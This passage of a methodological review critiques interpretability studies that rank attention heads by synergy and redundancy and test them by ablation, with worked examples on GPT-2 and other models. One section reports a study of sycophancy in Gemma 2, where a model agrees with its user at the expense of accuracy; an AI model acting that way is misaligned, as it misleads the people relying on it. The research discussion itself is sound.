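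The same ambiguity affects a much larger set of measurements from outside language modelling. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed features three at a time from Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in cells. For features from the same biological pathway, the joint effect averaged 0.59 times the sum of the single effects, compared with 0.74 for pairs. Of 5,000 effects on later features, 4,703 were smaller than the sum and only seven were larger. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is massively redundant and contains no gates that require several features at once.

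The gates in the table suggest the opposite. If a later feature required all three earlier ones, removing any one would do the full damage, and removing all three would do no more. The ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the individual effects would be one third, or one half for a pair, so ratios below one can't rule out such a gate. Interchangeable copies would give ratios above one. The Geneformer results do show that the features' effects overlap, but relays or gates that need several inputs could cause this overlap just as well as redundancy could.

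The choice of damage measure can also make independent units appear to interact. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit of the correct token relative to the only alternative, and together add 4. Removing both lowers the logit difference by 4, exactly the sum of their separate effects. The probability of the correct token, however, falls from 98.2% to 88.1% without one head and to 50% without both. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the intact model, the kind of measure that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use, is then about 0.11 bits for either head and 0.87 bits for both. The joint damage is about four times the sum of the separate damages, although neither head affects the other. Interactions measured in logits are therefore not comparable with those measured in divergences.

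### Ten heads in GPT-2

Aghilar and colleagues applied joint ablation to indirect object identification, the best-studied task in this field. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier traced how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, does this. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that a name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads pass this information to name-mover heads, which avoid the repeated name and copy the other one to the output.

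The experiment covers ten of these heads. For each of the 1,024 ways to keep some and replace the others with their average output, Aghilar and colleagues measured the loss $L$, which is low when the model strongly prefers the correct name to the repeated one. For heads $i$ and $j$, they then compared the gain from restoring both with the sum of the separate gains:

$$\Delta_{ij}(C) = G_{ij}(C) - G_i(C) - G_j(C),$$

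where $C$ is the set of other heads that they kept, and $G$ is the fall in the loss when the heads named in its subscript join that set. A positive value means that the two heads help more together than separately. Each pair has 256 possible sets $C$, and the largest positive value becomes the pair's synergy, while the size of the most negative becomes its redundancy.

The other heads matter because an interaction may appear only in the right company, as it does in three-way parity. But taking extremes also means that one pair can count as strongly synergistic and strongly redundant, in different settings. Aghilar and colleagues later extended the analysis to 26 heads, and the averages for several kinds of pair were:

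| Pair | Synergy, 10 heads | Redundancy, 10 heads | Synergy, 26 heads | Redundancy, 26 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| Induction and previous-token | 0.282 | 0.000 | 0.156 | 0.060 |
| Two name-movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |

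Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one. Two of these results make sense. Induction and S-inhibition heads do successive parts of one job, and they are synergistic in both versions. Duplicate-token and induction heads are alternative ways to notice a repeated name, and they are more redundant than synergistic in both versions, though the difference is clear only in the smaller set.

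Aghilar and colleagues also claim that pairs with the same role are mostly redundant. Their ten-head values contradict this, since both name-mover pairs and S-inhibition pairs have more synergy than redundancy. With 26 heads, these pairs are slightly more redundant than synergistic, so their classification depends on which other heads the experimenter is prepared to remove. The ten-head results are also inconsistent, because the strongest pair reportedly has a synergy minus redundancy of 0.193, but the four induction and S-inhibition pairs average 0.380. The broad contrast between roles is more credible than any individual value.

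The paper's main finding is about heads that testing one head at a time would miss. Each gain below is the increase in preference for the correct name when a head is added.

| Head (layer.number) | Role | Gain with the other nine removed | Largest gain in any setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name-mover | −0.052 | 0.534 |
| 10.0 | Name-mover | −0.235 | 0.783 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.020 | 0.441 |
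| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 1.815 |

Heads 9.9 and 4.11 have almost no effect alone but a fair effect when combined with certain other heads. Head 10.0 is a weaker example because it makes the output noticeably worse on its own. Its effect of −0.235 is about as large as the positive effect of one of the S-inhibition heads (0.222), so Aghilar and colleagues somewhat overstate the case when they call it nearly invisible.

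This one-at-a-time test also differs from a standard ablation, because it restores one head while the other nine are missing instead of removing one head from an intact model. A name-mover that no longer receives information about which name to avoid is unlikely to pick the right one. The gain from restoring a head also depends on the chosen set. For head 8.6, it fell from 0.467 to 0.017 when the set grew from 10 to 26 heads. The result of a standard single ablation wouldn't change, because it removes the same head from the same model. The published scores show that several heads depend on others, but they don't show that standard ablation would overlook these heads.

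### Backup heads and self-repair

Ordinary ablation does overlook some heads, for a different reason. When Wang and colleagues removed GPT-2's name-movers, heads that had contributed little, which they called backup name-movers, began to copy the correct name. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported a similar effect between whole attention layers and named it the Hydra effect. In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found that this *self-repair* also occurs when single heads are removed on ordinary text, but that it is incomplete and varies a lot between prompts.

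Self-repair can make removing two heads together do more damage than the sum of removing each alone. In an invented example, a main head adds 3 to the correct token's logit and a backup head adds 0.5, but the backup's contribution rises to 2.5 when the main head is removed. Removing the main head lowers the total from 3.5 to 2.5, and removing the backup lowers it to 3. Removing both lowers it to 0, so the joint damage is 3.5, while the separate damages sum to 1.5. Shreyas and colleagues' convention counts this as synergy, yet the excess arises because one head can replace the other.

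Recordings of the intact model may not reveal this arrangement. A backup head that is inactive until the main head fails shares little information with it beforehand, so a method that looks for shared information in recordings would not classify the two as redundant. Heads that do share information, and therefore score as redundant, may still be unable to replace each other, as in the relay.

Some repair requires no dedicated backup. A transformer rescales the residual stream before reading it, so removing one contribution makes the others relatively larger. Suppose two heads each add 3 in the direction of the correct token, and everything else in the stream has length 8 at right angles to it. The stream has length 10, and after rescaling to length 1 its component towards the correct token is 0.6. Removing one head would halve this to 0.3 if the scaling stayed the same, but the stream is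 now shorter, about 8.5, so the component is 0.35. The rescaling has made up about a sixth of the loss without any head changing its behaviour.

The newest data on backup heads come from Aghilar and colleagues' analysis of 26 heads, six of which are backups. Each of the six makes the output worse when the other 25 heads are removed. When each is tested in the setting where it helps most, two help appreciably (by 0.41 and 0.51) and the other four add between 0.02 and 0.18. This is consistent with backup heads that help only when the main heads are missing and the earlier heads are working. Neither removing a single head nor restoring a single head creates both conditions.

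The per-head redundancy score in the same analysis fails to identify the six backup heads, although the paper's introduction says the method separates "redundant backup heads" from synergistic pairs. The score is a head's gain when it is restored alone minus its smallest gain in any setting. None of the backup heads scores above 0.19. The highest scores, 3.07 and 2.70, belong to two negative name-movers, heads that normally make the model less likely to predict the correct name. A backup head gains little when restored alone because its inputs are missing, so its score is low.

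Aghilar and colleagues cite head 9.6 as evidence of backup behaviour because it lowers the preference for the correct name by 1.21 in its least favourable setting. But a pure backup should have no effect, rather than a harmful one, when other heads are doing the job. Their table also lists 9.6 as a main name-mover, so its large negative value needs a different, or at least more complicated, explanation.

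Self-repair also affects comparisons between layers. Only components that run after the removed head can compensate for it, so a head in the middle layers has many more potential replacements than one in the last layer. But removing a middle head can also disrupt more of the later computation. Experiments have to measure how these two effects balance whenever the synergistic and redundant heads are at different depths.

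### Sufficient but not necessary

Researchers can also argue for redundancy by comparing the effects of adding a signal and removing it. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) did this for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. They prompted a Gemma 2 model to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. For each mode, they found eight directions in the residual stream that distinguished it from a neutral condition.

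Adding the approval-seeking directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the corresponding change in behaviour, and adding the warmth directions reproduced 86%. Removing the same kind of directions from a sycophantic run had little effect. The effect was below 0.07 for every mode, on a scale where 0 is the effect of removing random directions and 1 is the effect of deleting the layer's whole activity. Jain and colleagues conclude that the model represents the modes redundantly.

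An OR gate behaves this way. If both inputs are 0, switching on either one turns the output on, and if both are 1, switching off either one has no effect. With an AND gate, switching on one input has no effect if both are 0, but switching off either one turns the output off if both are 1. The approval and warmth results look like OR. Conflict avoidance fits less well, because adding its directions reproduced only 40% of the behaviour. Directions that are neither sufficient nor necessary may be the wrong ones.

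Yet the two gates have the same redundancy and synergy under MMI, so resembling OR doesn't show how much redundant information there is. The resemblance does suggest that the model has another route to the same behaviour, though that route may not involve a second copy in the same place. When Jain and colleagues excluded the identified directions at layer 18, a classifier could recover a mode from the remaining activity only 29 to 41% of the time, not far from chance with three or four classes. They also removed the directions at only one layer and only for the last token, so the prompt that asked for sycophancy was still there for later heads to use again.

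The comparison also scores adding the directions by the behaviour it reproduces, but removing them by the change in next-token probabilities. A more direct test would remove the directions, block later heads from reading the prompt, and then do both together, using the same measure of damage each time. If each intervention alone did little but the combination stopped the sycophancy, that would show that the prompt acts as a backup for the directions.

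## What happened when ranked attention heads were removed

Two teams have interfered with attention heads ranked by synergy score. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues removed heads one after another and measured how far the model's predictions shifted. In a separate test, they added random noise to a quarter of the heads and measured accuracy on mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues removed heads in three different orders while models answered arithmetic questions. Both teams report that high-scoring heads matter more than others, but the strength of this evidence depends on how they altered the heads and measured the effects.

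### Behaviour divergence

Many of the 60 prompts, such as a request for a poem about a desert journey, have no right answer, so Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues couldn't simply count mistakes. They used *behaviour divergence*, the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the next-token distributions of the intact and the ablated model. For a prompt $q$ with a response of $T$ tokens, it is

$$D(q) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{x} p_t(x)\,\log\frac{p_t(x)}{p'_t(x)},$$

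where $p_t(x)$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $x$ at step $t$, and $p'_t(x)$ is the probability that the ablated model gives to the same token.

As an example, take a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, and a response of three tokens. With the logarithm to base 2, the divergences are:

| Step | Intact model (A, B, C) | Ablated model (A, B, C) | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
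| 1 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 2 |

At step 2, token A contributes 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5, token B contributes nothing, and token C contributes 0.25 × log₂ 0.5 = −0.25. The behaviour divergence is the average of the last column, 0.75 bits. Nearly all of it comes from step 3, where the intact model put all its probability on one token and the ablated model did not. The measure has no upper limit, so a few such tokens can dominate the average for a whole response.

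At every step, both models receive the text that the intact model generated. Otherwise, one early difference would inflate all the later ones. For example, if the prompt asks why people wear sunglasses, the intact model might begin with "To" and the ablated model with "People". If each then continued its own sentence, their next predictions would differ mainly because the preceding words differed.

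Behaviour divergence can miss damage to a model's ability to plan an answer, and it can't show how errors build up, because the ablated model is given text that the intact model wrote. If the intact model has already written "15 − 5 =", for example, the ablated model only has to calculate the result and doesn't have to work out that it should subtract.

The divergence also counts changes that do no harm. Suppose the intact model gives "big" a probability of 0.9 and "large" 0.1, and the ablated model reverses them. The divergence is 2.5 bits, although the sentence means the same. It would also be 2.5 bits if the two tokens were the right and wrong answers to a sum.

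### Removing heads in order of synergy

In the cumulative experiment, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues removed attention heads one after another, starting with the highest synergy-redundancy rank, and measured behaviour divergence as they went. For comparison, they removed heads in random order and repeated this five times. Behaviour changed more when they removed the synergistic heads first.

Any two removal orders start from the same intact model and would end with the same model if every head were removed. The evidence is therefore how early the curve rises. A gap between the curves near the start means that the top-ranked heads matter more than a typical head.

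The figure has no curve for removing the most redundant heads first, so it can't show whether redundant heads matter less than a typical head. Importance might decline steadily from the most synergistic heads to the most redundant, or the heads at both ends of the ranking might be important and those in the middle dispensable. The synergy-first and random curves could look much the same in either case.

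The preprint doesn't explain exactly how the team removed a head. Removing a head can mean setting its output to zero or replacing the output with its average. These methods can have different effects because later layers may rely on a constant that the head adds to every token, and only zeroing removes that constant.

One natural way to program "zero out a head" doesn't remove a head, as Huang (2026) points out in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* Suppose a layer has two heads that each produce two numbers. The layer's output projection, which contains the final matrices of all its heads, turns these four numbers into a new vector, and each entry of that vector mixes contributions from both heads. Zeroing the first two numbers *before* the projection removes the first head, but zeroing the first two entries of the vector *after* it removes only part of each head's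 contribution. Nothing suggests that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues made this mistake, but their description doesn't rule it out.

### Noise in the query and output projections

The other test used MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems with definite answers. The team added Gaussian noise to the query and output projections of the 25% most synergistic heads, of redundant heads, or of randomly chosen heads. Accuracy fell most with noise in the synergistic heads and least with noise in the redundant ones.

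This test includes a comparison with redundant heads, which the cumulative figure lacks. But if importance rises with rank for any reason, we would expect the top quarter to matter most and the bottom quarter least, with a random selection in between. The three-way ordering is therefore one finding about the ranking rather than separate findings about synergistic and redundant heads.

The two kinds of noise do different things. The query projection turns the residual stream into the head's query vector, so noise there changes which earlier tokens the head attends to. Noise in the output projection changes what the head writes. If $v$ is the head's weighted sum of values, $W$ its output matrix and $E$ the noise added to that matrix, the head writes

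$$(W+E)v = Wv + Ev.$$

If the entries of $E$ are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the stream has $d$ dimensions, the unwanted term $Ev$ is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ times as long as $v$. With $\sigma = 0.01$ and $d = 2{,}500$, this factor is 0.5. A head whose $v$ has length 10 would add noise of length 5, and one whose $v$ has length 2 would add noise of length 1.

The preprint doesn't report the scale of the noise, so it is hard to tell how severe the treatment was. Very weak noise would leave all three versions of the model close to normal, and very strong noise would bring all three close to zero accuracy. Any gap between the groups would appear between these extremes, and its size would depend on the scale. Using the same $\sigma$ for every head also gives the three groups equal noise only if their heads have outputs of similar length. Repeating the test at several scales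 and reporting how much noise each group added to the stream would help with both problems.

Adding noise to a head also differs from removing it, because redundancy protects a model better against a missing signal than against a misleading one. Suppose two heads each add 1 to the correct token's logit, and either contribution is enough. Removing one head leaves a contribution of 1, so the model still answers correctly. If noise makes one head add −3 instead, the total is −2, and the model answers incorrectly despite the other head's contribution. If noise in the redundant heads did little harm, the reason may be that later layers are insensitive to what those heads write, or that those heads added little noise, rather than that other heads compensated for them.

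### Middle layers that can be deleted

The results are surprising in one respect, because other researchers have found that models can often do without their middle layers. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite ShortGPT, in which Xin Men and colleagues argued that layers are more redundant than expected, and work in which models learned to skip middle layers. They also cite a study suggesting that early layers contribute more than intermediate ones.

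Their explanation is that the pruning studies used tasks that don't require much integration. On this view, the middle layers are dispensable for simple tasks but essential for combining information in new ways, which mathematical problems require. This is plausible, and the MATH result fits it. Zhang and colleagues similarly note in the first version of their paper that models usually tolerate losing a whole layer, except on multi-step problems such as GSM8K and MATH.

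If high-scoring heads matter mainly for integration, removing them should affect the grammar corrections among the 60 prompts little more than removing random heads does, but affect prompts that require several steps much more. An equal gap in every category would suggest that these heads are important in general rather than specifically for integration.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues treat mathematical reasoning as a proxy for generalisation. For the brain, they predict more specifically that stimulating the synergistic core should impair a person's ability to transfer a learned rule to a new context, but not their ability to carry out the task they learned. MATH accuracy alone doesn't separate these two abilities. The prediction would be easier to test in a language model, where an experimenter could teach a rule with examples in the prompt, ablate the high-scoring heads, and compare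 accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar cases.

They also see a parallel between the ablation results and the human brain, where high-synergy regions are the most vulnerable when people lose consciousness through injury or anaesthesia. But the brain evidence concerns what happens to those regions during unconsciousness, while the ablations concern what happens to the rest of the system when an experimenter interferes with such regions. The two findings could therefore differ without contradiction.

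### Three removal orders on GSM8K

Zhang and colleagues removed heads cumulatively, and their experiment includes the missing redundant-first curve. They ranked heads by orientation score (synergy minus redundancy) and removed them from the highest score down, from the lowest score up, or in random order. As they removed more heads, they tested the model on GSM8K questions and counted the answers whose final number was exactly right. They averaged the random curve over several orders "when available", so some random curves may come from a single order.

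The main result is for Gemma3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model with 12 billion parameters, whose accuracy fell fastest when the most synergistic heads were removed first. For the other models, a table uses check marks to show whether a pattern appeared, but not how strong it was. An appendix has the curves for three Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B, also without printed values.

According to the summary, removing synergistic heads first "consistently" did more damage than removing redundant heads first, but only "typically" did more than removing heads at random. For Llama, the commentary mostly explains what a faster decline *would* mean, without giving its size. The difference from the redundant order therefore appears to be general, but the difference from a random order is less certain.

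In the first version of the paper, the same kind of experiment produced "a performance crash of up to 400 percent". The text doesn't name the measure, but it can't be accuracy, which can't fall by more than 100 percent. The revision uses exact-match accuracy, which is a clear improvement.

Here the ablated model writes its own answer, so errors can build up, which the behaviour divergence measure rules out. This makes the test more realistic, but it can also make small differences look large. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens at which a mistake would ruin the answer. If removing one group of heads causes a 1% chance of a mistake at each of these tokens, accuracy falls to 37%. If removing another group causes a 2% chance, accuracy falls to 13%. Accuracy can also drop steeply because the model stops producing a readable final answer, which exact-match scoring counts as a failure even if the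 model can still reason. Huang recommends a continuous measure that stays away from its floor and ceiling, and the probability of the correct answer would be one.

Removing the most redundant heads first often removes several copies of the same information together. If accuracy still fell more slowly in this order, either enough copies remained elsewhere or GSM8K doesn't depend much on the information those heads carry.

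Zhang and colleagues excluded the first and last layers so that damage to reading the input or choosing the final token wouldn't affect the comparison. This is reasonable if the question concerns internal computation, but it may have favoured the expected result. Redundant heads are supposed to be most common in these outer layers, and some of them may be essential. Running the experiment with and without these layers would show whether the exclusion matters.

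The printed equations for removing a head appear to contain an error. The text describes zeroing the head's slice of the query projection and its slice of the output projection, but both equations zero slices of the output projection. Whichever way that matrix is stored, one of these slices belongs to the head and the other cuts across all heads. The first equation was probably meant to name the query matrix. If so, the method is sound, because zeroing the head's slice of the output projection is enough to remove its effect. If the code followed the printed equations, every removal would also have deleted part of the output of the other heads in that layer, which is the error Huang describes, and the curves would partly compare layers instead of heads.

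### Skipping whole layers

Zhang and colleagues also intervened on entire layers in four ways. Each time, they disturbed a source layer $s$ and measured the change in what a later layer $l$ adds to the residual stream.

| Intervention | What the researchers did | Where they measured the change |
|---|---|---|
| Full ablation | Skipped layer $s$ throughout | Average contribution of each later layer |
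| Prompt-only ablation | Skipped layer $s$ while the model read the prompt, then restored it | Average contribution of each later layer |
| Subtraction, all positions | Subtracted what layer $s$ wrote from the input to layer $l$, and recomputed only layer $l$ | Every position in the text |
| Subtraction, later positions | Made the same subtraction | Only positions after a chosen point in the response |

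For the two ablations, the measure is the relative disturbance

$$D(s,l) = \frac{\lVert \bar C_l - \tilde C_l^{(s)} \rVert_2}{\lVert \bar C_l \rVert_2 + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar C_l$ is the average vector that layer $l$ normally adds, $\tilde C_l^{(s)}$ is the corresponding average after the intervention, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A value of 0.5 means that the change is half as long as the normal contribution. For the subtractions, the researchers calculate this ratio at each position and then average, which is safer. If a layer's contribution changes by +1 at one position and −1 at another, the average contribution doesn't change at all, and the ablation formula gives zero.

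The four interventions measure different effects. Full ablation captures every route from one layer to another, including routes through the layers between them. Prompt-only ablation tests whether information that a layer writes while the model processes the question still affects the answer. Subtraction isolates the direct route, because the layers in between have already run normally.

In all five models, the strongest disturbances tended to come from interior source layers. The sensitive region was narrow in Qwen3-4B and wider in Qwen3-14B. Gemma's pattern was broad and varied from layer to layer. Llama also showed stronger effects from its intermediate layers, even though synergistic and redundant heads alternate there.

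These experiments support the view that later layers depend on the middle of the network, but they don't use the synergy score. Skipping a layer removes its feed-forward network and all its attention heads, which have different scores. The measure also leaves out a layer's direct effect on the output. Skipping a late layer could cause little disturbance because few layers come after it, even if that layer is essential for choosing the next token.

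Another problem with the subtractions is that layers that write longer vectors usually cause more disturbance when removed, whatever the vectors contain. The first version of the paper reported that the stream changes most in the middle layers, in length and direction combined. Subtracting a random vector of the same length would show how much of the effect is due to size. If the real contribution caused much more disturbance than the random one, this would be good evidence that later layers use its content.

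### How far the two studies agree

The three head experiments resemble each other less in their interventions than in the way they rank heads:

| | Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, removal | Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, noise | Zhang and colleagues, removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Difference of ranks | Difference of ranks | Difference of raw values |
| Heads affected | Growing number | 25% | Growing number, without the first and last layers |
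| Intervention | Method not stated | Gaussian noise of unstated scale | Zeroed projections |
| Comparison | Five random orders | Redundant heads and random heads | Redundant-first and random orders |
| Measure | Behaviour divergence | MATH accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
| Reported result | Synergistic-first changes behaviour more than random | Synergistic heads matter most, redundant heads least | Synergistic-first does more damage than redundant-first, and typically more than random |

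Zhang and colleagues, a separate group, partially replicated the original result. They used different prompts and a different way of combining the two atoms, and also found that removing high-scoring heads did more damage than removing low-scoring ones. The original result is therefore less likely to have depended on the particular prompts, on the use of ranks or on behaviour divergence as the measure.

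It is a much weaker replication of the claim about synergy, because the two teams computed their scores in mostly the same way. If the score mainly identifies heads whose activity is predictable, both teams have found that predictable heads matter, and their agreement doesn't show whether synergy matters.

Riedl and Rosas claim more than the experiments show when they call the synergistic core "causally necessary" for capabilities that demand integration. They also write that synergistic information "collapses sharply" under targeted damage while redundant codes degrade gracefully. Their discussion relies on the original preprint, which Rosas co-wrote, and offers no new ablations of attention heads. Supporting that contrast requires comparing the shapes of two curves, but the original cumulative figure has only the synergistic one. Zhang and colleagues' curves suit that comparison better,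 though without printed values it is hard to say how much the shapes differ.

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a replication, successful or failed, that ranks heads by a different activity signal or a different definition of synergy. The most useful next experiment would keep Zhang and colleagues' three removal orders but rank the heads by a measure that assigns zero synergy to independent units, such as the one Liardi and colleagues proposed.

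## Whether the comparisons isolate synergy

In both language-model studies, removing high-scoring heads did more damage than removing other heads. But high-scoring heads may differ from the rest in more than their synergy. For instance, they cluster in the middle layers and may write longer vectors. To show that synergy causes the extra damage, an experiment needs a *matched control*, a set of heads that resembles the ablated set in these respects but has less synergy.

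### Matching the layers

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report that their synergistic, redundant and random sets have identical parameter counts. They don't describe matching the sets by layer, and neither do Zhang and colleagues. Without layer matching, the synergistic set comes mostly from the middle of the model, the redundant set mostly from the two ends, and the random set from everywhere. If heads in the middle matter more for any reason, we would expect the same order as in the MATH results, where ablating the synergistic set did the most damage and ablating the redundant set did the least.

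Huang's study of GPT-2 small includes a control that deals with this. The model had to complete a repeated sequence of four words, so after "w1 w2 w3 w4. w1 w2 w3" it should predict w4. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads alone and used half of the examples to pick the five heads whose removal most reduced the log-probability of the right word. The other half served to compare these five with 1,000 random sets of five heads, and with 1,000 sets that had the same number of heads in each layer but included none of the five. (A nat, the unit in the table, is about 1.44 bits.)

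| Set of five heads | Average damage per head (nats) | Middle 90% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 0.412 | |
| Random | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Random, same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

Matching the layers raised the control's average damage by three quarters, but this was still far less than the damage from removing the selected heads, so depth explains little of the effect in this case. Huang's control takes little compute because it averages the effects of removing heads one at a time. The synergy experiments remove many heads together, so their controls would also have to remove many heads together.

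Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, removed groups. (This is a different Wang from the one who traced GPT-2's name-movers.) He measured how closely the directions that each head writes match the directions that later heads read, and used these measurements to divide the heads into communities. He then ablated the community that contained most of the model's *induction heads*, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. The test prompt was a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of it. A model that can copy predicts the second block far better than the first, and the *induction gain* measures the difference:

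$$G = \bar\ell_{\text{first}} - \bar\ell_{\text{second}},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss per token in a block. GPT-2 small has a loss of 12.61 nats on the first block and 0.21 on the second, which gives a gain of 12.40. Wang reports the percentage of this gain that each ablation destroys. For the controls, the table gives the median of five random sets.

| Model | Heads in community | Community removed | Control with same layers | Control with same size only |
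|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |

In the two smaller GPT-2 models, the choice of control makes no difference. In Pythia-160m, ablating the layer-matched sets did four times as much damage as ablating the sets matched only for size. An experimenter who used only size-matched sets would credit the community with damage that ablating other heads in the same layers can also do.

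In Pythia-2.8B, ablating the layer-matched control did nearly as much damage as ablating the community, but 222 of the control's 443 heads belong to the community. The community holds more than half of the heads in 17 of the layers, so Wang didn't have enough other heads to match it and filled the gaps with community members. The size-matched control shares no heads with the community, but it comes from different layers. We therefore can't tell from either control how much of the damage is due to depth.

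The synergy experiments could easily have the same problem. In a model with 34 layers of eight heads, the top quarter of the ranking is 68 heads. If all of them were in the 12 middle layers, which have 96 heads, only 28 of those heads would be left for a control.

A simple way to control for depth is to rank the heads within each layer. Taking the two highest-scoring heads from every layer gives one set of 68, and taking the two lowest-scoring gives another, with the same depths and no overlap. If removing the first set still did more damage, depth could not be the reason. If removing either set did equal damage, the middle layers might still be important, but we couldn't use the score to tell which of their heads matter.

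### Matching the activity

As with whole layers, removing heads that write longer vectors will usually do more damage. With a Gaussian estimator, the synergy score doesn't depend on vector length, but high-scoring heads may still tend to write longer vectors.

An invented example shows what this would look like. Twenty heads from one layer differ in synergy and in the length of their output, and damage depends only on length:

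| | Long output | Short output | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| High synergy | 8 heads, damage 5 each | 2 heads, damage 1 each | 4.2 |
| Low synergy | 2 heads, damage 5 each | 8 heads, damage 1 each | 1.8 |

Ablating the high-synergy heads does more than twice as much damage on average, but synergy makes no difference among heads with outputs of the same length, so the comparison has to be made within the columns. The relevant length is that of the vector a head adds to the residual stream. The norm used in the score is different because it leaves out the head's last matrix.

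The comparisons also need to control for predictability, because unrelated heads score highly too if their activity is predictable. The experimenter could remove heads in order of how well each one's activity predicts its own next value. If this did as much damage as removing them in order of synergy, the ablation results would give no reason to prefer synergy as the explanation.

Comparing only heads that write vectors of equal length can also remove part of the effect being studied, if some heads write long vectors *because* they combine information from several sources. I would trust a result more if the experimenters reported it both with and without this control.

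### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Besides setting a head's output to zero (*zero ablation*) or to its average (*mean ablation*), experimenters can replace it with the head's output on some other input (*resample ablation*). The three methods disturb the model by very different amounts. If a head's output is a single number with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared changes are

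$$\text{zero: } \mu^2+\sigma^2, \qquad \text{mean: } \sigma^2, \qquad \text{resample: } 2\sigma^2.$$

Suppose a head's output has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. Setting the output to zero produces a mean squared change of 101, compared with 1 for replacing it with its mean and 2 for replacing it with its value on another random input. Nearly all of the change from zeroing comes from removing a constant that carries no information about the input, and removing it puts the model in a state that did not occur in training. Huang used zero ablation and says that part of the measured damage may come from this.

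Wang chose mean ablation for the same reason. It also suits the synergy question better than zeroing does, because the score depends on how a head's activity fluctuates, and mean ablation removes the fluctuations while keeping the average. Zeroing removes both, so if high-scoring heads happened to have large averages, it would make them look important even if their fluctuations mattered little.

The mean can also be a value that the head never produces. For example, a head that outputs +3 for plural subjects and −3 for singular ones has a mean near 0. Resampling avoids this by using a real output, but it may insert a plural signal into a sentence with a singular subject. Like noise, this misleading signal can do harm even if the model has a second copy of the right one. So if the gap between synergistic and random heads appeared under only one of these methods, the first explanation to consider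 would be that the method caused it.

### How many heads, and how many controls

In the MATH test, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues added noise to a quarter of the model's heads. All three groups of heads were the same size, so the number of heads can't by itself explain the difference between the groups. But the difference can still be hard to interpret, because adding noise to that many heads may impair the model generally.

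Ablation damages some models much more than others. In Wang's experiments, ablating about a fifth of the heads at random destroyed 2.4% of the induction gain in GPT-2 small and 63.5% in GPT-Neo. Removing the community from GPT-2 large, about a quarter of its heads, destroyed 108.5%, so the model then predicted the repeated block worse than the first one. Its loss on ordinary text also rose by 4.8 nats, which means the probability it gave to the correct next token fell by a factor of about 120 (on a geometric average). The model had therefore lost much more than the ability to copy. In GPT-2 small the loss rose by only 0.51 nats, a factor of 1.7, which makes the loss of copying much easier to interpret.

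A fall in MATH accuracy is ambiguous in the same way. Reporting the loss on ordinary text next to it would help, as would ablating less at a time. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, searched for important heads by zeroing random sets of 32, then ran a follow-up with sets of eight to reduce general damage.

Another problem is that a head's measured effect depends on which other heads have been removed. GPT-2's induction community includes a previous-token head. Removing that head alone destroyed 1.9% of the gain. Removing 24 other community members, with the induction heads left in place, destroyed 13.5%, and removing all 25 destroyed 72.9%. In an experiment that removed these 25 heads one at a time, the previous-token head would appear to account for about 2 points if removed first and about 59 if removed last.

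A ranking that happens to put related heads next to each other can produce a steep early drop even when few of those heads matter alone. Random orders rarely group heads this way, so a good control would include other groups of related heads. Wang's experiment also lacks this control, since he ablated only the community whose function he already knew.

The number of control sets matters too. For those 24 community members, the median of five random controls was 5.6%, but the worst of the five destroyed 36.1%, well over twice as much as the target set. Huang uses a standard formula for how surprising a result is under random selection:

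$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1},$$

where $B$ is the number of random sets and $k$ is the number that did at least as much damage as the target. With 1,000 sets, $p$ can be as low as 0.001. With the five random orders that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used for each model, it can't go below 1/6. They found the same direction in four models, so chance is an unlikely explanation overall. More random orders would mainly show how exceptional the synergy order is, and they wouldn't help at all with depth or activity.

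### One task and several measures

Both teams measured accuracy only on mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues say their findings may not extend to open-ended writing, code or long documents. The behaviour divergence experiment covers a wider range of prompts, but it averages the difference over all of them, so it can't show whether high-scoring heads matter especially for integration.

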